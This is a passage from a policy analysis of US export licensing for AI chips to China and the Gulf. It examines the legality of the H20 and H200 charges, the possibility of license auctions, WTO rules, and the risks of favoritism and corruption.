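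Congress may soon require some form of check. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act among the bills likely to go into this year's defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose signal-based checks, or audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the audits should be unannounced, not "periodic" as the bill calls them, because a buyer that knows the date can move chips beforehand. A House Rules Committee draft (2025) also accepted certifications from American companies that keep control of the chips, which would work for a Microsoft data center abroad but not for a Chinese buyer.

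Conditions can also put buyers off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Nvidia's worry that overseas customers will trust its chips less if the chips can report on them. Beijing also objects to tracking. If the condition made every company in the example value its license $1,500 less but reduced only A's harm, the result net of harm would be $590 million, barely better than barring A. Officials could avoid most of that loss by letting each buyer choose between accepting the condition and paying a higher harm charge. A would accept, because giving up $1,500 of value would save it $5,000 in charges. B would decline, because the condition doesn't reduce its harm. Accepting would commit A to something inspectors could check, unlike a company's own statement about how dangerous it is.

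## What the law allows the government to charge

US law gives officials wide discretion to refuse a chip sale but very little to charge for approving one. A statute bars fees for export license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Trump administration nonetheless announced charges of 15 percent of revenue for Nvidia's H20 and 25 percent for the H200. No court appears to have ruled on whether either charge is legal.

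### The ban on license fees

ECRA bars BIS from charging any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). The Congressional Research Service reported that no court had interpreted this sentence as of March 2026.

The H20 charge is the easier one to judge, because Nvidia was supposed to pay the government directly in return for licenses. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026 that he had refused the charge because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", as quoted in News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). The administration had announced the 15 percent charge as a deal, but Nvidia's position was that both ECRA and the Constitution barred it, and the company paid nothing on the H20, according to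 *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), a former House staff member's summary of the transcript.

The 25 percent charge is harder to judge because the government collects it as an import tariff. Whether it breaks the ban depends mostly on the words "in connection with", which critics read broadly. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has only moved the payment from the licensing desk to customs. The tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day, and Trump described the result as letting Nvidia export while the United States gets 25 percent. According to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the administration devised the tariff after Teter objected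 to a direct payment. If documents confirm that sequence, it would be good evidence that the tariff replaced a license fee.

The government could reasonably reply that Customs charges the duty when a chip enters the country, even if BIS later refuses the license, and that a chip made in Arizona would owe nothing when exported to China. The ban also lists three steps in reviewing an application and doesn't mention granting or using a license. A judge who reads statutes narrowly could conclude that Congress only wanted to stop BIS from charging for paperwork. But that reading would let BIS review every application for free and then charge $1 million to grant the license, which Congress can hardly have intended.

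### Taxes on exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Unlike ECRA, it binds Congress as well as the president. The Supreme Court has applied it for more than a century to charges much smaller than 25 percent:

| Case | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pace v. Burgess (1876) | 25-cent stamp on each package of tobacco for export | Court allowed it |
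| Fairbank v. United States (1901) | 10-cent stamp on shipping documents for exports | Court struck it down |
| Peck & Co. v. Lowe (1918) | Ordinary income tax on an exporter's net income | Court allowed it |
| United States v. IBM (1996) | 4 percent of premiums paid to foreign insurers | Court struck it down for goods being exported |
| United States v. US Shoe (1998) | 0.125 percent of the value of cargo loaded at ports | Court struck it down for exports |
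| Trafigura v. United States (2022, appeals court) | 8 or 9 cents per barrel of crude oil | Court struck it down for exports |

The IBM decision shows that a tax can be unconstitutional even if it doesn't single out exporters. The tax in that case also applied to domestic companies that bought foreign insurance, but the Court said that insuring a shipment is so closely tied to exporting it that the tax was effectively a tax on the export. An income tax is allowed because it applies to the exporter's profit from all sources, after the goods have been exported.

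In US Shoe, the government argued that the harbor charge was a "user fee", a payment for services, and that the money went to maintaining harbors. The Court accepted that the government may charge exporters for services it gives them. But the charge must roughly match the services, and the cost of dredging a harbor depends more on the size of the ship than on the value of its cargo. In Pace, by contrast, exporters paid 25 cents per package, whatever the tobacco was worth, for a stamp that helped prevent fraud.

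Dong draws the same test from Trafigura. A court checks whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it follows the cost of what the government provides. The H200 charge is 200 times the rate in US Shoe and rises with the price of the chip, while BIS does the same work on an order whether the chips sell for $10,000 or $30,000. The charge would almost certainly fail as a user fee, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration doesn't seem to have called it one. A charge that covered only the cost of the review, about 30 cents per chip in the earlier example of ten officials and 21 applications, would probably pass the constitutional test, but ECRA would still forbid it.

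The State Department lawfully charges weapons exporters a few thousand dollars a year to register. It licenses their exports under a different statute, which has no such ban on fees.

### Does an import tariff count as an export tax?

The government's best defense is that it taxes imports. Importers normally have no constitutional right to a refund when they re-export goods. Congress has allowed refunds by choice for most of US history, so a proclamation that withholds them doesn't look like an export tax on its face.

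The weakness of this defense is that the H200 comes to the United States mostly because BIS requires testing there before it will license a sale to China. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes on property only if the government doesn't levy them on goods "in course of exportation" or because of their intended exportation. A chip that flies from Taiwan to a laboratory in California and then to Shenzhen is arguably in the course of exportation the whole time, at least if the buyer has already ordered it.

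Customs records could largely settle whether the tariff is in effect a tax on exports. Nvidia's China sales account for at least $600 million of the $955 million in duty on this class of chips. If the rest came from chips that stayed in the United States, the tariff looks more like an ordinary import duty. If the rest also came from AMD's and Nvidia's exports, the tariff does little besides tax exports, because its exemptions for American buyers are broad.

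The Export Clause may not cover chips that go straight from Taiwan to China, because they aren't obviously "exported from any State". Dong notes that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil but that the Supreme Court hasn't squarely decided the question. If those cases are right, the 15 percent charge on H20s shipped from Taiwan probably didn't violate the Export Clause, although it still broke the ECRA ban. Routing the H200s through the United States gave the administration an import to tax, which helped its position under ECRA, but it also made the chips exports from a state, which hurt its position under the Constitution.

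### Fees, taxes and who may impose them

Even a charge that falls outside the Export Clause needs permission from Congress, which alone has the power to tax. Agencies do collect fees under a general fee statute, which the Supreme Court interpreted in National Cable Television Association v. United States (1974). The FCC had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court said that the statute lets an agency charge for the value of what it gives a particular company, but not for benefits to the public at large, because such a charge would be a tax.

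The Court also described a fee as following a "voluntary act", such as asking for permission to run a broadcast station. Supporters of the chip charges can argue that they fit this description, since nobody forces Nvidia to sell in China. The Cato Institute replies that an agreement can't make an unconstitutional tax legal, because otherwise the government could demand extra taxes in exchange for protecting a company against criminals. Trump said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something", which sounds much more like raising revenue than recovering a cost.

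The general fee statute can't rescue the charge either. It leaves in place any law that prohibits a particular charge, and ECRA contains one.

### The Section 232 tariff

For the H200, the president relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of a product after the commerce secretary finds that the imports threaten national security. Proclamation 11002, which he signed on January 14, 2026, cites a finding that American factories can't make enough semiconductors and that the country depends on foreign ones.

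Two Supreme Court decisions help the government. In Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin (1976), the Court unanimously upheld a per-barrel fee on imported oil, ruling that Section 232 allows license fees as well as quotas. In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law, but it observed that Section 232 does authorize duties. The federal appeals court for trade cases has also mostly sided with presidents on Section 232, including when Trump doubled the tariff on Turkish steel.

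But Algonquin concerned a fee meant to reduce oil imports, and the Court warned that it was not approving every measure with "even a remote impact on imports". The H200 tariff applies to chips that are only passing through the country and exempts those that Americans import for their own use, which are the ones that make the country dependent on foreign factories. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court could see this as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, rather than the reverse. It also notes that the administration first announced the arrangement four months before the commerce secretary reported the security threat that is supposed to justify it.

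Supporters can argue that the tariff encourages domestic production because a chipmaker could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. This is true in principle, but less convincing because the tariff exempts the far larger number of Taiwanese chips that go to American data centers. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on security, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, which ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, may weaken that tendency.

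Learning Resources probably matters more for what it implies about ECRA. If a power to regulate trade in an emergency doesn't include a power to tax it, then ECRA's power to control exports presumably wouldn't include a power to tax them even if the statute didn't ban fees.

### Is a winning bid a tax?

None of these cases involved an auction. A court would have to decide whether a company that bids $7,000 for a license is buying something from the government or paying a tax to export.

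An auction payment is arguably a purchase rather than a tax, because the bidder chooses the amount, can decline to bid, and gets a scarce right that its rivals don't. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2017, when business groups challenged the state's auctions of pollution allowances. Two of the three judges held that the payments weren't taxes, because companies bought the allowances voluntarily and received something valuable that they could resell. But the case concerned California's constitution, which has no equivalent of the Export Clause, and most export licenses can't be resold.

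Auction bids are arguably a tax because the government would be selling relief from its own ban. The winner of an oil lease auction gets oil that belonged to the public, but Nvidia already owns its chips. If bids didn't count as taxes, Congress could ban cotton exports and then auction the right to export cotton, and exporters would lose the protection of the Export Clause. An auction also raises about as much money as a per-chip charge could. In the example with five buyers, a charge of just under $7,000 per chip under the same cap would raise nearly the same $700 million as the auction. The user-fee exception doesn't help the government much, because a winning bid depends on what the chip is worth to a buyer such as Tencent, not on BIS's costs.

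A court would probably treat the bids as a tax, at least for chips that leave from the United States, though this is less certain than for a flat 25 percent charge. A reserve price would slightly weaken the government's case because officials would be setting a minimum charge. Harm charges that differ by buyer would raise the same problem, although officials could say they set those charges for security reasons. Pace gives that argument a little support because the Court allowed a small charge meant to prevent fraud.

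ECRA is a separate obstacle because it bars fees "in connection with" considering a license application. BIS would issue the license only to a company that had paid, so the payment looks like such a fee. Letting the Treasury sell the licenses, with BIS only checking the winners, would not separate payment from licensing any more than the tariff does now.

### What Congress could change

When Congress has wanted agencies to hold auctions, it has passed laws authorizing them. In 1993 it added competitive bidding for spectrum to the Communications Act in section 309(j), which also forbids the FCC to base public-interest decisions on expected auction revenue. A similar provision in an export law would address the fear that officials will approve risky sales for the money, though it would be hard to enforce against a president. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 lets the president sell certain import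 licenses at public auction. Congress has passed nothing comparable for exports, and BIS can't give itself that power.

Congress could repeal the fee ban and authorize fees or auctions in one ordinary law, but only a constitutional amendment could change the Export Clause. The most promising way around the clause would be to charge only for chips that never enter the United States. BIS would have to accept testing in Taiwan and rewrite the January 2026 rule, which limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States. Even then, the Supreme Court might disagree with the cases that limit the clause to American soil. The plan would also charge for chips made in Taiwan but exempt identical chips made in Arizona, so chipmakers would gain from moving production to the United States, which some in Congress might consider a benefit.

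The Constitution also allows Congress to restrict the sales themselves. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licenses to export certain chips to China and other countries unless Congress approves each license by joint resolution.

### Licenses that raise no revenue

A government that wants to allocate licenses by value, and doesn't need the money, has several safer choices.

BIS could give free licenses to approved companies and let them sell the licenses to one another. The Export Clause would probably not apply because the government would collect no money, and the Supreme Court described raising at least some revenue as an essential feature of a tax when it upheld the penalty for lacking health insurance in 2012. The fee ban would probably not apply either, since the buyer of a license would pay another company. BIS would have to change its regulations, which require its written approval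 before a holder can transfer a license. It could give blanket approval for trades among companies it has already cleared.

A free lottery raises no tax problem. But ECRA requires BIS to assess how a proposed export would affect the US defense industry and to refuse it if the damage would be significant, so officials would still have to review each applicant before the draw. Losing applicants would have trouble suing because ECRA exempts licensing from the general statute for challenging arbitrary agency decisions. A lottery also does poorly at getting chips to the buyers who value them most, unless winners can resell.

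**Auctions that return the money.** The way the government returns the money affects the bidding. If each winner got back a share of the proceeds equal to its share of the licenses, A would pay $280 million for 40,000 licenses and then receive 40 percent of the $700 million, which is also $280 million. The licenses would cost the winners nothing, so every company would bid absurdly high. Shares that officials fix in advance avoid this. With five equal shares of $140 million and a clearing price of $7,000:

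| Buyer | Licenses won | Pays | Receives | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | $280 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| B | 30,000 | $210 million | $140 million | $70 million |
| C | 30,000 | $210 million | $140 million | $70 million |
| D | 0 | 0 | $140 million | −$140 million |
| E | 0 | 0 | $140 million | −$140 million |

The result is the same as giving each company 20,000 free licenses and letting them trade. This approach is slightly less safe legally, because the government handles the money and A could argue that it has paid a $140 million export tax whose proceeds go to D and E. In US Shoe, the Supreme Court struck down the harbor charge on exports even though the money was earmarked. Officials also can't return the money on their own authority, because federal law requires agencies to deposit what they collect in the Treasury. Congress solved that problem for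 sulfur dioxide allowances in 1990 by specifying that the auction proceeds would not count as federal revenue. The Environmental Protection Agency held back a small share of power plants' allowances, auctioned them, and returned the proceeds to the plants.

An auction that sends $280 million to two Chinese companies that bought no chips would be politically awkward for the US government. New shell companies would also apply for approval just to collect a share. Giving the free licenses to Nvidia, AMD and other American sellers, and letting them sell to approved buyers, would keep the money in the United States. Nvidia would then collect most of the quota rent, as it can already do by raising its price.

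The government would still get some of Nvidia's gain from higher prices through the corporate income tax, which Peck allows. If Nvidia made an extra $700 million by raising its price from $30,000 to $37,000, the ordinary 21 percent rate would bring in $147 million. The rate of about 14 percent that Congress gives some export income would bring in $98 million. Either amount is much less than an auction could raise in theory, but the government could be fairly sure of keeping it.

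### Who could sue, and why they haven't

Exporters brought the main Export Clause cases by paying the charge and suing for a refund. Nvidia and AMD could do the same in the Court of International Trade, which generally allows two years for this kind of suit. Nvidia's refund could be $600 million or more.

The companies have good reasons not to sue. If a court struck down the charge, the government could refuse the licenses, which the Congressional Research Service thinks may deter them. The Cato Institute adds that they may fear other kinds of retaliation. Nvidia has less to lose on the H200 now that it has stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, but it still depends on BIS for its sales elsewhere, and the November 2026 rule requires licenses for more of those sales.

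Other people would have to show that the charge has injured them and that a ruling would help. Dong lists many candidates:

- Competitors in China, such as Huawei, lose sales when Nvidia gets a license.
- Cloud companies lose Chinese customers who can now buy chips instead of renting them.
- American AI companies face Chinese rivals with better hardware.
- Other buyers of Nvidia chips, and companies such as Apple that use the same factories in Taiwan, wait longer or pay more.
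- States such as California collect less income tax if the charge cuts Nvidia's profit.

Everyone on the list except the states objects to the licenses rather than the charge, so they would need to prove that the government wouldn't have granted the licenses without the payment. Trump's remarks help them, but BIS could point to its published reasons for the January rule, which don't mention money. Their position is also weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, because a court can't do much about sales that aren't happening.

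California's claim doesn't depend on why BIS granted the licenses, but the amount at stake is small. The state applies its 8.84 percent corporate tax to a share of a company's income based on the company's sales there. If a tenth of Nvidia's sales were in California, which is a guess, a $600 million charge would cost the state about $5 million in tax, and that may be enough for it to sue.

A court could hear these claims despite ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review. Dong argues that judges can still stop an agency from violating a clear and specific prohibition, and can still hear constitutional claims. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that the exception for specific prohibitions is very narrow, but a flat ban on fees is about as specific as a statute can be. A challenge to the tariff itself would have to target the president's proclamation, and courts overturn proclamations only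 for a clear misreading of the statute or a serious procedural failure.

The only lawsuits so far address the issue indirectly. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the government (Montgomery 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They claim that ECRA prohibits the payments, but winning would get them the records without ending the charge. The court does not seem to have ruled. An Intel investor brought a similar case over the government's 10 percent stake in that company (Bloomberg Government, *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*).

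A federal judge in Houston handling a chip-smuggling prosecution ordered the Justice Department to hand over White House records on the China chip deals. He withdrew the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

In *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, Shilov (2026) reports that Meeks accuses the administration and Nvidia of trying to do "something illegal". Meeks's party takes control of both houses in January 2027 and will be able to subpoena any legal advice behind the charges, so Congress may learn more about it than the courts do.

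### Trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licenses but exempts "duties, taxes or other charges". A country may therefore usually tax its exports but not cap them. The US Constitution takes nearly the opposite approach, since it allows limits on exports but prohibits export taxes.

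Article VIII of the GATT limits charges connected with exporting, other than duties, to the approximate cost of the services provided, and forbids using them to raise revenue. This is close to the user-fee test in US Shoe. A 25 percent license fee would violate the article, but a 25 percent export duty wouldn't. Collecting the money as an import tariff creates another problem, because the United States has promised other WTO members not to charge tariffs on most semiconductors.

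The WTO considered winning bids in China – Raw Materials, the case that the United States, the European Union and Mexico brought against China's limits on mineral exports, including the quotas it auctioned. They argued that the winning bids were illegal charges under Article VIII and under promises China had made on joining the WTO. In 2011 the panel rejected that claim, treating the bid as the price of a scarce quota rather than a fee for a government service. The following year the WTO's appeals body declared this part of the ruling to have no legal effect because the complainants hadn't explained clearly enough which measures broke which rules, so there is no binding answer on auctions. China still lost the case because the quotas themselves broke Article XI and China's conservation arguments didn't excuse them.

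A US cap on chips would break Article XI too, unless the security exception in Article XXI covers it. The exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in situations such as war or another emergency in international relations, or for goods that supply a military. The United States says that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, but should mostly leave the choice of measures to the member.

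Charging for licenses would weaken the American position somewhat. China could ask why a sale that threatens essential security becomes acceptable when the government gets a quarter of the price. The United States could answer that the cap and the review protect security and that the payment is separate, but it would then need another legal basis for the payment.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules may not matter much in practice in the near term. China filed a WTO complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, and it hasn't led to a ruling. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so a losing country can block a decision by appealing it.

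Other chip-exporting countries don't have an Export Clause. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, requires its own permits for exports of strategic technology, and charges importers and exporters about 0.04 percent of the value of their goods to fund trade promotion. US courts would strike down the charge on exports under US Shoe. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act also allows the government to hand out export quotas, free or for payment, when trade negotiations or agreements call for them. That law would give Taiwanese officials a starting point if they wanted to auction a quota, whereas American officials face a ban on fees.

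## Favoritism, bribery and public disclosure

When the government gives away export licenses or sells them for less than they are worth, companies have a reason to spend money on getting them. Economists call this rent-seeking. The spending can be legal, such as lobbying, or illegal, such as bribery.

### How much firms will spend to win a license

The economist Anne Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that competition for import licenses can use up their whole value. Some governments gave licenses to manufacturers in proportion to their factory capacity, so firms built factories they didn't need. The country lost the resources that went into the idle factories, in addition to the usual losses from restricting trade.

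Krueger estimated that Indian government controls created rents of 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 percent of national income, with about 10.3 billion coming from import licenses. An official committee had said that licenses sold for 100 to 500 percent of their face value, but Krueger cautiously used 75 percent. Krueger also estimated that rents on import licenses alone were about 15 percent of Turkey's national output in 1968. Nobody recorded what firms spent to get the licenses. These figures measure what the licenses were worth to their holders, which is an upper limit on the waste.

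Gordon Tullock, another economist, later worked out a simple model of such contests. Suppose n identical firms compete for licenses worth V in total, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Each firm spends until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings:

- Spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²
- Total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

If the licenses are worth $700 million, two firms would spend $350 million between them and five firms would spend $560 million.

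American companies seem to spend much less than this on politics, so the formula probably overstates what chipmakers would spend. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) asks why companies donate so little when policies are worth so much to them. The formula also treats all spending as waste, but a bribe only moves money from a company to an official. Bribes still do damage because the license may go to a riskier buyer and people start competing for the jobs that let officials collect bribes.

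### Donations and tariff exemptions

The best American evidence on favoritism comes from tariff exemptions. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials were supposed to consider whether a product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe harm, and whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial plans.

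In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas matched about 7,000 applications from publicly traded companies with the companies' political donations. Officials approved roughly one in seven. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's donations to Republicans was associated with a chance of approval about 4 percentage points higher, while the same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a chance about 3 points lower.

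Companies chose how much to donate, so Republican donors may simply have had stronger applications. But the opposite result for Democratic donations makes some innocent explanations less likely. If large companies with good lawyers simply wrote better applications, donations to either party should have predicted approval.

BIS had a similar problem with exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. In 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that officials had discussed requests with interested companies off the record, and had changed an internal criterion at the request of a company that opposed some of the exemptions. The inspector general said this made the process look neither impartial nor transparent, a less serious finding than bribery. The 25 percent tariff on the H200 gives officials the same kind of power, because the commerce secretary can grant exemptions from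 it.

### Indonesian lobster larvae and palm oil

Indonesia's fisheries minister, Edhy Prabowo, lifted a ban on exporting lobster larvae in May 2020, and the ministry began choosing which companies could export them. Exporters had to ship through one freight company, which charged 1,800 rupiah per larva, and some of the money reached the minister. A court convicted him in 2021 of taking bribes worth about 25.7 billion rupiah ($1.8 million) and sentenced him to five years in prison. The bribes were hard to see from outside because exporters paid them as a shipping charge. Officials could hide payments for chip licenses in the same way if they were able to steer sellers to a particular testing laboratory or server assembler.

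The palm oil case looks even more like the January 2026 chip rule. Cooking oil ran short in Indonesia in early 2022, so the government let companies export palm oil only if they first sold a share, initially 20 percent, at home at a controlled price. The trade ministry's top official for foreign trade, Indrasari Wisnu Wardhana, approved exports by companies that hadn't met the requirement. In January 2023 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and a higher court later raised this to eight. Prosecutors charged him with enriching the companies at the state's expense, not with taking bribes.

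Indonesia's requirement was a clear number, but officials decided whether to check it. The chip rule similarly requires sellers to certify that exports won't delay American orders, and an official can favor a seller by accepting a false certification without changing any rule. Corruption can also move to the courts. In March 2025, Indonesian judges cleared three palm oil groups in a related case. Prosecutors arrested the judges for taking bribes to clear the companies, and courts later convicted them. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling that had cleared the companies.

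### India's 2G spectrum licenses

In January 2008, India's telecommunications ministry, under A. Raja, issued 122 licenses for second-generation (2G) mobile service at a price set in 2001. The ministry said it would serve applicants in the order they applied, but after the applications had arrived, it moved the cutoff date a week earlier. It then gave companies less than an hour's notice to collect their letters on the afternoon of January 10. Priority went to whoever met the payment conditions first, and some companies already had their bank drafts ready.

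One of the winners, Swan Telecom, paid under $400 million for its licenses and within months sold about 45 percent of itself to the Emirati company Etisalat for about $900 million. India's national auditor estimated that the government had lost up to 1.76 trillion rupees by not charging a market price, while criminal investigators put the loss at about 310 billion rupees.

The Supreme Court canceled all 122 licenses in February 2012, calling the process arbitrary. That November the government auctioned the spectrum with a high reserve price. It hoped for about 280 billion rupees and got 94 billion, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. Later auctions raised far more. The weak first result shows how unreliable an estimate of a license's value can be without bids, but it doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong about 2008, because the market had changed by 2012.

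In December 2017 a trial court acquitted Raja and all the other defendants, ruling that prosecutors hadn't proved their case. The investigators appealed, and the Delhi High Court agreed in March 2024 to hear the appeal. The acquittals are consistent with the cancellation of the licenses, because a process can be unfair enough for a court to cancel its results even if nobody can prove that money changed hands. The cancellation also hurt companies that had built networks and done nothing wrong.

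### How officials and bidders corrupt auctions

An auction moves favoritism to other steps. Much of it can happen before bidding starts, when officials write the rules to suit one company. In 2007, Slovakia's construction ministry advertised a contract worth about €120 million for five days on a notice board inside its own building, and the winners had ties to the party that controlled the ministry. Chip officials could similarly limit the bidding by requiring every bidder to have experience with clusters of a certain size.

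In the example with five buyers, the licenses clear at $7,000 and A wins 40,000 of them. Suppose an official finds a reason to disqualify B:

| | B takes part | B disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| License price | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Government revenue | $700 million | $400 million |
| A's gain | $200 million | $320 million |
| C's gain | 0 | $120 million |

A could offer the official up to $120 million to keep B out. With a reserve price of $6,000, keeping B out would save A only $40 million, so a reserve price also reduces the bribe A could offer.

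Officials can also leak bids. Ingraham (2005), in *A Test for Collusion between a Bidder and an Auctioneer in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied New York City school construction contracts, where a corrupt official saved the favored contractor's envelope for last and then read out a price just below the lowest rival's. If companies pay what they bid for chip licenses, a company that planned to offer $7,500 and learned that $6,001 was enough would save about $60 million on 40,000 licenses. A leak is worth less in a uniform-price auction, because a winner's own bid usually doesn't set the price. Encrypting electronic bids until the deadline removes most of the opportunity for leaks.

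Bidders can also collude without an official's help, as in the spectrum auctions, but an official who wants to protect them can ignore the evidence or disqualify newcomers.

The last opportunity for favoritism comes after the sale, when officials can soften the license terms. A company that expects this can bid more than honest rivals and recover the money later. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004) covers about 1,000 contracts in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments renegotiated 30 percent of them, on average about two years after the award. The figure was 46 percent for contracts awarded to the best bidder and 8 percent for those that officials negotiated directly. A company that negotiated good terms in the first place has little to renegotiate. With chips, the favor might be a later deadline, a weaker inspection requirement or permission to substitute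 a better chip. Officials could commit in advance to offering any change to all the bidders, or to canceling the license and selling it again.

### Where officials keep power

| Decision | Case-by-case review | Fixed fee | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies qualify | Officials, for each application | Officials, for each company | Officials, before the sale |
| How many chips each company gets | Officials | Officials, if requests exceed the cap | The bids, within any limit per buyer |
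| Price | None | Officials set the rate and any exemptions | The bids, above a reserve price that officials set |
| Conditions and enforcement | Officials | Officials | Officials |

The most a company would pay for a favor is the value of the licenses minus their official price. Company A values its 40,000 licenses at $480 million, so it could pay up to that much if officials give them out free. With a fee of $3,000 per license, the limit is $360 million. In an auction that clears at $7,000 per license, A can win without help if it is an approved bidder, but it would still pay up to $200 million to be approved.

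In this example, an auction therefore reduces the reward for bribery by more than half but does not remove it. It also gives outsiders fewer decisions to watch, though a single corrupt decision, such as disqualifying B, changes the result for everyone. None of the methods does much to prevent corruption in enforcement, where an official can help a company by not opening an investigation.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's contacts with Commerce

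In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Most of the account of what happened next comes from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, which compiles news reports and official statements.

One of them told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed BIS investigators about the case in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet. Hours after they forwarded the emails to Kessler, he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year the Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to the Justice Department.

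The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure and has been "aggressively enforcing its rules". In a joint statement on November 17, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. Agencies often step back when prosecutors take over, so the transfer alone isn't evidence of favoritism. Singapore's government, which had asked the United States for help in September 2025, said it received "limited information or assistance". Public Trust Tracker finds no record of a payment to an official in the case.

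Teter confirmed some contacts in a sworn interview with House investigators. He spoke to Kessler to learn more about the investigation after Singapore police questioned a Megaspeed executive, and he told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). The two chairmen, who both want tighter controls, wrote in that summary that there are "real questions" about whether Nvidia acted improperly on Megaspeed's behalf.

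A supplier has a good reason to ask whether its customer is under investigation, because it may have to stop shipping. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, after Megaspeed refused to let it inspect facilities in Malaysia. Passing the conversations on to the company under investigation is harder to justify, though the summary doesn't establish that Teter told Megaspeed's lawyer anything confidential. Nvidia also didn't tell the US government that it had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list.

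On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed, its customers and others (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). One is a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro whom prosecutors had already charged in a related case. The charges are unproven. They don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of direct involvement, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

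The interview also describes how Kessler shared draft security conditions for the H200 licenses with Teter, who warned that Chinese customers might object to them. The customers saw a draft, proposed changes, and asked for Maginfra and New Matrix, the two firms with empty offices, to assemble the servers. Regulators often discuss conditions with applicants to avoid setting ones that nobody can meet. But here buyers were helping to write the rules meant to restrain them, and the public couldn't see which conditions changed as a result.

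### Business ties and the Gulf approvals

The most serious claims about the Gulf approvals concern the president's family. In May 2025, MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment fund, said it would pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial. The families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, have stakes in that company. The issuer invests the money it receives for the currency, so at 4 percent interest the deal would bring in about $80 million a year. Two weeks later, the White House announced an agreement that would give the United Arab Emirates access to large numbers of advanced chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, which was expected to receive many of the chips.

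The New York Times described the two deals in September 2025 and said it had no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. The White House said that the president takes no part in business deals that bear on his official duties. In early 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump took office, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved and that the deal had nothing to do with chips. Trump said he hadn't known about it.

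Nobody has proved that the investments affected the approvals. The Emirates had been asking for chips since before Trump returned to office, and Commerce approved as many chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42. That suggests a common policy toward the Gulf, although the Trump family has business in Saudi Arabia too. The timing would look bad even if the policy was sound. The federal conflict-of-interest statute exempts the president. An auction among approved buyers wouldn't have changed much, because the contested decision was whether to let the Emirates buy so many chips at all.

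### What the law keeps secret

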